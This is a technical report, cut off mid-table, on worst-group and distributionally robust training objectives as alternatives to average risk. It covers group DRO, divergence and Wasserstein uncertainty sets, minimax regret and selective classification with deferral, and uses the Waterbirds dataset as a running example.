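# Worst-group and distributionally robust objectives as alternatives to average risk

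## Average risk, worst-group risk and deferral

Worst-group and distributionally robust objectives are goals for training or tuning a machine-learning model based on its worst performance instead of its average. The usual practice is to minimise the average error over many examples, but a model can do very well by that measure and still fail on a small, recognisable part of its cases. For example, doctors commonly treat pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, with a chest tube, which is visible on a chest X-ray. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes how a model can come to rely on such devices and then fail on patients who have the fluid but no tube. That group matters most clinically because it includes people whose condition may have gone undiagnosed and untreated.

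A worst-case objective would train the model to do well on the group where it performs worst. A hospital could also keep the model unchanged and have it refer doubtful films to a radiologist. Someone then has to decide how doubtful a film must be before the model refers it, and that decision can also take a worst case into account.

### Loss, average risk and worst-group risk

A loss is a number that scores one prediction against the correct answer, with higher numbers for worse predictions. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that its average is the error rate. Training normally uses a smoother loss that also depends on how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, since the 0–1 loss does not move until an answer flips. Write $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an input $x$ whose correct label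 is $y$. If cases come from a distribution $P$, the average risk is the expected loss:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

Nobody knows $P$ exactly. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard training procedure, therefore picks the parameters with the lowest mean loss on the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

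Now suppose that the cases fall into $m$ groups, which someone has defined in advance. Group $g$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of all cases, and $R_g(\theta)$ is the expected loss within it. The average risk and the worst-group risk are then two ways of boiling the same list of numbers down to one:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \sum_{g=1}^{m} \pi_g R_g(\theta), \qquad R_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \max_{g} R_g(\theta)$$

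The shares appear in the first formula but not the second. Most experimental papers report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the groups.

The worst-group risk is a special case of something more general. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) starts from an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$, a collection of distributions that the model might meet in use, and minimises the highest expected loss over that collection. If $R_Q(\theta)$ stands for the expected loss when cases come from the distribution $Q$, the objective is:

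$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} R_Q(\theta)$$

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) take $\mathcal{Q}$ to be the set of all mixtures of the given groups, a setting called group DRO. The supremum is then the maximum of the group losses. The loss under any mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and a mixture consisting entirely of the worst group attains that value. Minimising the worst-group loss therefore guards against any change in how common the groups are, but not against changes within a group.

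### Spurious correlations and the Waterbirds pictures

Many of the groups in this literature come from spurious correlations. A correlation is spurious here when an attribute predicts the label in the training data but might not when the model is used. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) collects several examples from earlier work. In ImageNet, a large image collection, most pictures labelled "butterfly" also show flowers, and most pictures of a tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding it. Networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their X-ray images.

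*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a spurious correlation in terms of probabilities. Let $x_{\text{core}}$ be the features that determine the label $y$, such as the shape of the bird, and let $a$ be the attribute, such as the background. The correlation is spurious if, in the training data, the attribute is much more probable given the label and the core features than given the core features alone, $p(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg p(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$, but the two probabilities are equal in the test data. Each combination of a label and an attribute value is a group, so two labels and two attribute values make four groups.

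The standard example is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues built for this purpose. They started with bird photographs annotated with each bird's species and pixel-level outline. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, puffins and mallards, as "waterbirds" and all other species as "landbirds". They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or natural lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from a separate collection of scenes. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. The task is to identify the type of bird, but a model that uses only the background will be right about 95% of the time on this set.

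*ExMap* (2024), which presents a method for finding such groups without labels, lists the number of images in every group. The percentages are calculated from those counts.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 642 |
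| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | 642 |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Sagawa and colleagues deliberately gave the validation and test sets a different mix from the training set. If they had kept the 95–5 split, the test set would hold only about 64 waterbirds on land, and an accuracy of 60% on that group would have a standard error of about six percentage points. The actual test set has 642, which reduces the standard error to about two points. They could choose the mix because they controlled how the images were made. They also warn that in an ordinary application the validation set would be as skewed as the training set, which would make tuning for the worst group noisier.

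Waterbirds is a small, artificial dataset that contains errors. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some of the background scenes already contained birds, so a picture labeled "landbird" might also show a waterbird, and that some landbirds were mislabeled because the species have similar names. Some apparent model failures on rare groups may therefore be due to errors in the dataset. Waterbirds is still used, for example in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), which keeps the same four groups.

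### How an average hides a group

Suppose that a model gets 40% of waterbirds on land wrong and 2% of everything else. If the groups appear in the same proportions as in the training data, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the examples and add 0.012 × 40 = 0.48 percentage points to the average error. The other three groups add 0.988 × 2 = 1.98, which brings the average error to about 2.5%. A reader who saw only the 97.5% accuracy would have no reason to suspect that the model gets 40% of one group wrong. Even if the model got every waterbird on land wrong, the group would add only 1.2 points. The example is close to a real result, since the ERM model that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence had an accuracy of 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

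ERM provides little incentive to repair such a failure. Forty per cent of 56 images is about 22, and 22 mistakes among the 3,498 landbirds on land would be an error rate of 0.6%. Both sets of mistakes raise the average 0–1 loss by the same amount, so training to minimize that average will favour whichever set is easier to fix.

Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends on the group weights as well as the model, so it is hard to interpret without knowing those weights. The same hypothetical model has an average error of 6.2% instead of 2.5% if we count mistakes over the test set as it stands, where waterbirds on land make up 11.1% of the pictures. For this reason, Sagawa and colleagues compute accuracy separately for each group in the test set and weight the results by the training shares.

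### Systems that can defer

So far the model has had to answer every case, but many systems can instead hand a case to a person. The technical literature calls this selective classification, or classification with a reject option, and says "abstain" where this report says "defer". Such a system has a model that proposes an answer $\hat y(x)$, a confidence score $c(x)$, and a deferral threshold $\tau$. It acts on the proposed answer if $c(x) \ge \tau$ and defers otherwise.

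A common confidence score is the probability $p$ that the model gives to its preferred answer. For two-label tasks, Jones and colleagues rescale it to half the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which is zero when the model gives both labels equal probability and grows as $p$ rises. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that, for thresholding, the score only has to rank likelier mistakes lower and need not be an accurate probability.

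Two quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system acts, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \Pr[c(x) \ge \tau], \qquad R_{\text{sel}}(\tau) = \Pr[\hat y(x) \ne y \mid c(x) \ge \tau]$$

If a system receives 1,000 cases, defers 200 and makes 24 mistakes on the other 800, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 3%. Neither figure includes the time a person spends on the 200 deferred cases or the mistakes that person makes. Jones and colleagues also define both quantities within a group, by counting only that group's cases, and the group figures can differ greatly from the overall ones at the same threshold.

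Choosing $\tau$ requires a calibration set of labelled cases that were not used in training. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the problem. One can maximise coverage while keeping selective risk at or below a set limit, or minimise selective risk while keeping coverage at or above a set level. The second is easier to carry out. For 90% coverage, one sorts the calibration cases by confidence and sets $\tau$ at the 10th percentile.

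A ceiling on risk takes more care, because a threshold can look safe on the calibration set by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure searches through candidate thresholds and computes an upper bound on the true error rate for each, given the number of mistakes among the accepted cases. It divides the permitted chance of failure among the candidates it tries. They applied it to a network with an error rate of about 6.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used roughly 5,000 held-out images to set the threshold. They asked for an error rate of at most 1% and allowed a 0.1% chance that the guarantee would fail. The resulting system acted on 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The guarantee covers the error rate on new accepted cases from the same distribution, with all groups pooled.

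One could also assign penalties to mistakes and deferrals, and defer whenever the expected penalty for acting is higher. Geifman and El-Yaniv don't take this approach because the penalties are often hard to specify; their example is an autopilot that must decide when to disengage. Setting a target for risk or coverage avoids specifying the penalties, although any threshold still implies some relative weighting of mistakes and deferrals.

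### Training a model and setting its threshold

A worst-case objective can enter at either stage, and the literature makes it easy to run the two together, since both versions contain a maximum over groups. In training, the objective selects the parameters:

$$\min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta)$$

In threshold setting the parameters stay fixed, and the only thing left to choose is $\tau$. One version asks for the highest coverage at which no group's selective risk exceeds a ceiling $r$:

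$$\max_\tau \; \text{coverage}(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_g R_{\text{sel},g}(\tau) \le r$$

Training can change the model's answers, while a new threshold changes only which cases are deferred. If a model is confidently wrong about waterbirds on land, no single threshold will remove those mistakes without also deferring many correct answers about other birds. Unlike training, a threshold can always eliminate the system's mistakes on every group by deferring every case, but the system is then useless, so a worst-case rule for deferral needs a limit on how much coverage it may give up. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, whereas a group-wise threshold requires group labels only on the calibration set.

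Some methods can change a trained model's predictions but don't let it defer on any case. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) use a validation set to rescale the model's scores for the different labels, aiming for good performance under the worst mix of classes or groups within a chosen distance $\delta$ of a target mix. At $\delta = 0$ the goal is average accuracy under the target mix, and as $\delta$ grows it approaches worst-case accuracy.

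The classifier and the rejection rule are commonly developed separately, but they don't have to be. Jones and colleagues study models that are trained without regard to deferral and given confidence scores afterwards, which they describe as the common setting. Geifman and El-Yaniv suspect that the best results would require training the classifier and the rejection rule together. But somebody who buys or inherits a model can usually set only the threshold, and evidence that a worst-case objective helps in training is not enough to decide whether to use one for setting the threshold.

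Yang and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to changes in the group mix reduces overall accuracy on the training distribution, and that a practitioner may have good reason to prefer that accuracy. The hypothetical model above has an error rate of 40% on the small group and 2% elsewhere. A second model that errs on 4% of every group would make more mistakes overall at the training mix, where the small group is 1.2% of cases (4% against 2.5%), but fewer once that group exceeds about 5.3% of cases. Anyone who is sure the share will stay at 1.2%, and who considers all mistakes equally bad, should keep the first model. The argument for the second rests on doubt about the future mix, or on the view that fewer mistakes elsewhere cannot make up for what is owed to the people or cases in the small group.

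## Choosing which worst case to guard against

Every objective in this family has the form $\min_\theta \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} R_Q(\theta)$, so anyone using one has to choose which distributions belong in $\mathcal{Q}$. A set that is too small protects the model against very little, while one that is too large makes every model look equally bad. Even the choice between two reasonable sets can change which of two models has the lower worst-case risk.

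The same example applies to all the sets below. A small group makes up 5% of cases. Classifier A gets 21% of that group wrong and 1% of everything else, so its average error is 2% (0.05 × 21% + 0.95 × 1% = 2%). Classifier B gets 3% wrong in both groups, so A is better on average.

### Mixtures of known groups

Let $P_1, \dots, P_m$ be the distributions of cases within each group. The uncertainty set of group DRO contains every mixture $\sum_g q_g P_g$ with non-negative weights $q_g$ that sum to 1, and its worst case is the group with the highest loss. The worst-case error is 21% for classifier A and 3% for classifier B, so B ranks above A, the reverse of their ranking by average error.

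To guard against a change in how common each group is, such as a hospital starting to see more patients without chest tubes, someone has to decide what the groups are. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) suggest grouping by class, by sub-category within a class, or by the time and place of collection. They suggest the last option because data collected in the same circumstances will probably become more or less common together.

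The full set has no radius to choose, but one can limit how far the mix may move. If the small group will never exceed 20% of cases, classifier A's worst-case error is only 0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 5%. Hu and colleagues limit the mix more generally, by bounding the average squared change in the groups' relative frequencies, $\sum_g \pi_g (q_g/\pi_g - 1)^2 \le \rho$. As long as $\rho$ is small enough that no group's weight would have to go below zero, the worst-case risk is

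$$R_{\text{avg}}(\theta) + \sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\sum_g \pi_g \big(R_g(\theta) - R_{\text{avg}}(\theta)\big)^2}.$$

The second term measures how unevenly the model performs across groups. At $\rho = 1$ it adds 4.4 percentage points to classifier A's error, for a total of 6.4%, and nothing to classifier B's.

Splitting the data into finer groups also enlarges the set of distributions to guard against. If every case is its own group, a single mistake makes the worst-case error 100%.

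### Balls around the training distribution

Without groups, one can instead include every distribution that is close enough to the training distribution $P$. A common measure of closeness is an f-divergence:

$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[ f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right) \right]$$

Here $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The ratio $dQ/dP$ is how common a case is under $Q$ relative to $P$, so a ratio of 2 means that the case is twice as common under $Q$. The uncertainty set is the ball of all $Q$ with $D_f(Q \,\|\, P) \le \rho$. Cases can be more or less common under these distributions than under $P$, but cases with no probability under $P$ can't appear.

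For the chi-square divergence, $f(t) = (t-1)^2$, the worst case has a simple formula. Write $L = dQ/dP$. Since $\mathbb{E}_P[L] = 1$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$R_Q(\theta) - R_P(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[(L-1)(\ell - R_P(\theta))\big] \le \sqrt{\rho \,\text{Var}_P(\ell)}.$$

The bound is exact if the weights $L = 1 + \sqrt{\rho/\text{Var}_P(\ell)}\,(\ell - R_P(\theta))$ are all non-negative. Under the 0–1 loss, a classifier with error rate $p$ has a loss variance of $p(1-p)$. At $\rho = 1$ the worst-case error of classifier A is therefore

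$$0.02 + \sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} = 0.02 + 0.14 = 16\%.$$

The worst distribution gives each mistake a weight of 8 and each correct answer a weight of 6/7. Mistakes then make up 0.02 × 8 = 16% of cases. The formula holds up to a radius of 49, where the worst-case error reaches 100%.

A radius of 1 is easier to interpret when compared with a concrete shift. If a group with share $\pi_g$ grows to make up all cases, the new distribution is at a chi-square distance of $1/\pi_g - 1$ from the old one, which is 19 for a group of 5%. A ball of radius 19 gives classifier A a worst-case error of 63%, three times its actual error on that group. The ball also contains distributions that put more weight on the classifier's mistakes wherever they occur, and these may not arise from any realistic process. Sagawa and colleagues cite this kind of pessimism as a reason to build the set from groups.

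Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study a family of divergences in which $f(t)$ grows like $t^k$. The chi-square divergence is the case $k = 2$, although they include a factor of one half, so their radius of 0.5 is the radius of 1 used above. With $k_* = k/(k-1)$, they show that the worst-case risk equals

$$\inf_{\eta}\Big\{ \big(1 + k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}\; \mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell - \eta)_+^{k_*}\big]^{1/k_*} + \eta \Big\},$$

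where $(u)_+$ means $\max(u, 0)$. The right-hand side replaces the search over distributions with a search over one number, the cut-off $\eta$, and only losses above the cut-off count. A smaller $k$ gives a larger ball and puts more emphasis on the highest losses.

That emphasis means more data is needed. Duchi and Namkoong show that the gap between the learned model's worst-case risk and the best achievable one shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/2}$ for $k = 2$, but only as about $n^{-1/3}$ for $k = 1.5$, and that no method can do much better in general. Halving the gap takes roughly four times as much data for $k = 2$ and eight times as much for $k = 1.5$.

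They don't claim to know the right $f$ and $\rho$, and they describe how to choose them in general as an open question. They offer two heuristics. The first is to sort the training data by the value of the outcome, cut it into five equal groups, hold out a fifth of each, and pick the settings whose model does best on its worst held-out group. The second is to tune on a small extra dataset from a population on which models do worse than average, if one is available. Both heuristics use variation in the available data as a stand-in for future shift, and the formal guarantee still covers only the ball defined by the chosen $f$ and $\rho$.

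The same ball can also account for sampling error in the training data, with future cases still coming from $P$. The radius then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, because more data reduces this error. But it doesn't make next year's patients less likely to differ from this year's, so a ball meant to cover such a change needs a radius that stays fixed as $n$ grows.

In one simulation with a fixed radius, Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on 100 examples with 10% of the labels flipped, then tested them on data in which they had rotated the true boundary between the classes. Without rotation, ERM had the lowest average loss. Under large rotations the order reversed, and the most robust setting, $k = 1.5$, had the lowest loss. They measured the hinge loss, which grows with the size of a mistake, and the choice of loss matters a great deal.

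### The worst fraction of cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Its uncertainty set contains every distribution with $dQ/dP \le 1/\alpha$, which is the same as every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of $P$. Its dual formula is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \inf_{\eta} \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell(\theta; x, y) - \eta)_+\big] \Big\}.$$

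For a continuous loss, the best $\eta$ is the loss value that the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases exceeds, and the formula then equals the average of the losses above it. Training can minimise over $\theta$ and $\eta$ together.

For the 0–1 loss and an error rate of 2%, the expression in braces is $\eta + (0.02/\alpha)(1 - \eta)$ when $\eta$ is between 0 and 1, which is where the minimum falls. At $\alpha = 0.05$ this equals $0.4 + 0.6\eta$. The minimum is at $\eta = 0$, and the worst-case error is 40%, because the worst 5% of cases consist of the 2% that the classifier gets wrong and another 3% that it gets right. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the expression is $2 - \eta$, the minimum is at $\eta = 1$, and the worst-case error is 100%. This figure is uninformative because every classifier with an error rate of 1% or more has the same worst-case error.

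CVaR requires no group labels, only the size of the smallest subpopulation that matters, which is easier to discuss than a radius. But worst-case objectives are often used because of small subpopulations, and CVaR of the error rate stops being informative for these. For the ERM model that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence on Waterbirds, CVaR at 1.2%, the share of waterbirds on land, is 100%, while the model's actual error on its worst group is 40%.

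When the loss varies by degree, CVaR can protect a worse-off population without group labels. Duchi and Namkoong use squared error to estimate one central value for a mixture of populations with normally distributed outcomes. Suppose that 90% of people belong to a population centred on 0 and 10% to one centred on 10. Minimising the average loss gives an estimate of 1. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, the CVaR estimate approaches 5, which minimises the loss of whichever population is worse off.

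### Why a divergence ball can leave the ranking unchanged

The chi-square and CVaR calculations for classifier A depended only on its 2% error rate, not on which cases it got wrong. Hu and colleagues prove that this holds for f-divergence balls in general. Under the 0–1 loss, worst-case error is an increasing function of average error, so both rank classifiers in the same order.

The proof imagines an adversary who chooses the weights. Take any weighting that the ball allows, and replace the weights on the classifier's mistakes by their average, and likewise for its correct answers. The total weight on mistakes stays the same, and because $f$ is convex the divergence doesn't increase. The adversary therefore loses nothing by using just two weights, $r_1$ for mistakes and $r_0$ for correct answers:

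$$\max_{r_0,\, r_1 \ge 0} \; p\,r_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad p\,f(r_1) + (1-p)\,f(r_0) \le \rho, \quad p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0 = 1$$

This problem depends on the classifier only through its error rate $p$. If $p$ rises, the adversary can spread the same total weight over more mistakes, which uses less of the allowed divergence, and can use the remainder to increase that total.

The result requires the 0–1 loss, a ball that allows any reweighting of individual cases within the divergence limit, and a worst-case error below 100%. Once a classifier's worst-case error reaches 100%, all classifiers with a higher average error are tied with it. The result also holds for error rates on a finite sample, so choosing hyperparameters by worst-case validation error over such a ball selects the same ones as choosing by average validation error.

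Networks train on smoother losses, so the theorem doesn't imply that DRO and ERM produce the same model. Hu and colleagues also show that if the model can represent any function and the true distribution is available, then for common losses such as cross-entropy the robust objective has a solution that predicts the most probable class under the training distribution, just as the ordinary objective does. For limited models with a single real-valued output, including binary classifiers, they show that any stationary point of the robust objective on a finite dataset is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. A steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers and mislabelled examples. In regression, the robust objective may still provide robustness, since the training loss is usually also the loss that matters in use.

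Group structure escapes the theorem because the adversary must give every case in a group the same weight. Making the small group more common brings in its correct answers along with its mistakes, so the location of the mistakes now matters. The two classifiers show the difference:

| Worst case over | Classifier A | Classifier B | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution only (average error) | 2% | 3% | A |
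| Chi-square ball on individual cases, radius 1 | 16% | 20.1% | A |
| Subpopulations of at least 5% (CVaR) | 40% | 60% | A |
| Subpopulations of at least 1% (CVaR) | 100% | 100% | tie |
| Chi-square ball on group shares, radius 1 | 6.4% | 3% | B |
| All mixtures of the two groups | 21% | 3% | B |

Hu and colleagues also fitted linear models to eight datasets and compared the methods by worst-case error under a limited change in the class mix. On the Adult dataset, ERM had an average error of 15.3% and a worst-case error of 30.4%. Training with a ball on individual cases gave almost the same figures, 15.4% and 30.4%. Training with a ball on class shares gave 18.7% and 19.1%, a large reduction in worst-case error with a moderate rise in the average. This method had a lower worst-case error than ERM on seven of the eight datasets and practically tied with it on the eighth. Some advantage was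 to be expected, because the comparison used the score that this method targets. The ball on individual cases beat ERM on two datasets, which is consistent with the theorem because training used cross-entropy.

### Wasserstein balls

A model may also meet cases that its training data did not contain at all, such as images from a new scanner. Reweighting old cases can't represent this. A Wasserstein distance instead measures how much it would cost to turn one distribution into another by moving probability from place to place:

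$$W_p(Q, P) = \inf_{\gamma} \left( \int c(z, z')^p \, d\gamma(z, z') \right)^{1/p}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are cases, $\gamma$ ranges over all plans for moving probability from one distribution to the other, and $c(z, z')$ is the distance from $z$ to $z'$. The limit applies to the average distance moved when $p = 1$, and to the distance that any single case may move when $p = \infty$.

The 2% error rate no longer determines the worst case. If labels stay fixed and no input may move further than $\varepsilon$, the worst-case error is the share of cases the classifier already gets wrong, plus the share it gets right but would get wrong after a move of at most $\varepsilon$. If the second share is 5%, the worst-case error is 7%. For another classifier with the same 2% error rate, the second share might be 30%, making the worst-case error 32%. Classifiers with the same average error can therefore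 have different worst-case errors over a Wasserstein ball, but not over a divergence ball.

The drawback is that someone must specify the cost $c$. For example, pixel-by-pixel distance between two photographs is easy to compute but is a poor guide to whether they show the same bird. *Conformal-DRO* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) points out that a poor choice of cost can protect against irrelevant changes, while a poor choice of radius leaves decisions either fragile or too cautious. It lists concentration bounds, asymptotic approximations and validation data as the usual ways to set the radius. A concentration bound gives a radius at which a ball around the observed sample contains the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that this radius depends on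 properties of the unknown distribution, so setting it requires assumptions about that distribution. Long and colleagues use such balls to calibrate thresholds as well as to describe the general method.

A radius chosen in this way covers sampling error and shrinks as data accumulate. Zhang and Zhu object that the uncertainty doesn't always shrink. Two patients with identical records may respond to a treatment differently because they have different subtypes of a disease, and each patient supplies only one outcome. Collecting more records gives a more accurate average over such patients but doesn't show which distribution applies to the next one. Zhang and Zhu construct a set of distributions intended to contain the next patient's with a chosen probability. This assumes that past and future patients are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so it still matters how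 the population might change.

### Shift within known groups

Group mixtures allow the groups' shares to change in any way but assume that the distribution within each group stays fixed. That is a strong assumption for a small group, because a handful of training examples may represent it poorly. For example, the Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds on land. If they all happened to be ducks and the model later had to classify gulls on land, the task could become harder even if the group shares stayed the same.

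Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, combine the two kinds of shift in one set. In the notation used here it is

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g} q_g Q_g \;:\; d_1(q, \pi) \le \rho,\ \ d_2(Q_g, P_g) \le \varepsilon_g \text{ for every } g \Big\},$$

where $d_1$ measures the change in the group shares and $d_2$ the change within a group. Setting every $\varepsilon_g$ to zero and removing the limit on the shares gives back group DRO. Jo and colleagues also leave the shares unlimited, on the grounds that in this setting people usually have no reliable knowledge of the future mix.

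Within groups, the method uses a Wasserstein distance with $p = \infty$. An f-divergence would only reweight the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so if they all showed ducks, it could not account for gulls. The method measures the distance between two images in the network's last hidden layer, where distances should reflect meaning better than pixel distances do, and it forbids moves that would change the label. The radius for each group is $\varepsilon_g = \varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $\varepsilon$ is a setting to tune. On Waterbirds, this lets images of waterbirds on land move about eight times as far as the 3,498 images of landbirds on land.

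Solving this problem exactly is difficult, so Jo and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g \, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Big[ \sup_{\|z' - z(x)\| \le \varepsilon_g} \mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(z'), y\big) \Big]$$

In this formula, $z(x)$ is the last hidden layer's representation of the input, $h_\theta$ is the final layer, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. For each training example, the procedure shifts the representation slightly in the direction that raises the loss, by at most $\varepsilon_g$. It then updates the group weights, much as group DRO does, and finally the network. The objective is an upper bound because some shifted representations may not correspond to any possible image. Jo and colleagues expect the difference to be small in modern networks but don't prove it.

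Measuring distance inside the network being trained creates a further difficulty. If the hidden layer doubled its outputs and the final layer halved its weights, the predictions would be the same, but a shift of $\varepsilon_g$ would be half as large relative to those outputs. The formula doesn't fix the scale, so the protection a given $\varepsilon$ provides depends on other parts of training, such as penalties on large weights.

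### Groups with unavoidable error

All of the sets so far involve comparing losses, but some groups have a high loss however good the model is. Suppose the lowest achievable error is 1% on a group of sharp images and 30% on a group of blurred ones. Model C gets 2% of the sharp images and 32% of the blurred ones wrong, while model D gets 15% and 31% wrong.

The worst-group error is 32% for C and 31% for D, so D is better under a minimax objective, even though its error is 13 points higher on the sharp images and only one point lower on the blurred ones. Since no model can bring the error on blurred images below 30%, that group determines the value of the objective, and the error on sharp images has no effect until it is just as high.

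Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose to compare regrets instead. The regret of a model on a distribution is its loss minus the lowest loss that any model in the class could achieve there:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \Big[ R_Q(\theta) - \inf_{\theta'} R_Q(\theta') \Big]$$

*Minimax excess risk* is another name for the same idea, used for example in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023). When the lowest achievable loss is the same on every distribution in the set, minimising the worst regret and minimising the worst loss give the same answer. In the example they differ:

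| | Error, sharp | Error, blurred | Worst error | Regret, sharp | Regret, blurred | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 2% | 32% | 32% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Model D | 15% | 31% | 31% | 14 | 1 | 14 |

Model C is now clearly preferable. Agarwal and Zhang use an even simpler case to prove that the two objectives can disagree. The task is to guess the average of a quantity that is always 0.1 in one population and a fair coin flip between 0 and 1 in the other, and the guess must be either 0.3 or 0.6. Under squared error, minimising the worst loss selects 0.6, because it is slightly better for the coin flips, but its worst regret is 0.21. The worst regret of 0.3 is only 0.03, so minimising the worst regret selects 0.3.

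Regret can also lead to a poor choice, as another example from Agarwal and Zhang shows. Suppose that three models have losses of 0, 0.50 and 0.51 on one distribution, and 1, 0.90 and 0.40 on another. Their worst regrets are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.51, so minimax regret selects the second model. Minimising the worst loss would select the third, which is worse than the second by only 0.01 on the first distribution and better by 0.50 on the other. The first model causes the problem because its loss of 0 on the first distribution is the standard for regret there. No acceptable compromise can match that loss, and the first model itself is useless on the other distribution.

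The main practical obstacle to using regret is that the lowest achievable loss has to be estimated. Agarwal and Zhang do this by finding, for each distribution in the set, the model that best fits training data weighted to match that distribution. When a large network can fit every group's training data almost perfectly, as Sagawa and colleagues' ERM models did, these estimates are all close to zero. Regret on the training data is then nearly the same as loss, and the correction for noise disappears. Avoiding this requires estimating the lowest loss on held-out data, which is scarce for small groups.

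Their guarantee is also weak for small groups. It adds to the best achievable worst regret an error term proportional to $B/\sqrt{n}$, where $B$ is the largest weight that any distribution in the set gives to a case. If the set includes a distribution containing only the smallest group, $B$ is one divided by that group's share of the data. For Waterbirds that is about 86, and $86/\sqrt{4795}$ is about 1.2, ignoring constants. If the loss runs from 0 to 1, regret can't exceed 1, so a bound of that size is uninformative.

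Whether an error is unavoidable also depends on what is held fixed. If the blurred images come from an old scanner in a poorer hospital, no model working from those images can have an error rate below 30%, but a new scanner would remove that limit. Regret is a sensible basis for choosing between models C and D, because the choice doesn't affect the quality of the images. But patients at that hospital still face an error rate of about 30%, so anyone deciding whether to use the system there needs to know the loss as well as the regret.

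## Training a model for its worst group

Group DRO takes its worst case over every mixture of the known groups, so training a model for it means solving

$$\min_\theta \max_{q} \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g R_g(\theta),$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. Since the maximum always falls on the worst group, one could find that group at every step and train only on it. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings, and theirs shifts the weights gradually instead.

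### The algorithm

The algorithm starts from some initial parameters and weights, for example equal weights, and then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with the same probability for every group, and draw a training example $(x, y)$ from it.
2. Raise the group's weight exponentially with the loss: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; x, y))$.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
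4. Take a gradient step scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x, y)$.

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the model change. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write the weight update for all groups at once, which makes its effect easier to see:

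$$q_g^{(t)} \propto q_g^{(t-1)} \exp\!\big(\eta_q \hat R_g(\theta^{(t-1)})\big)$$

Here $\hat R_g$ is the average training loss in group $g$. Suppose that four groups have equal weights, their losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5, and $\eta_q = 1$:

| Group | Old weight | Loss | Old weight × exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.276 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.305 | 0.15 |
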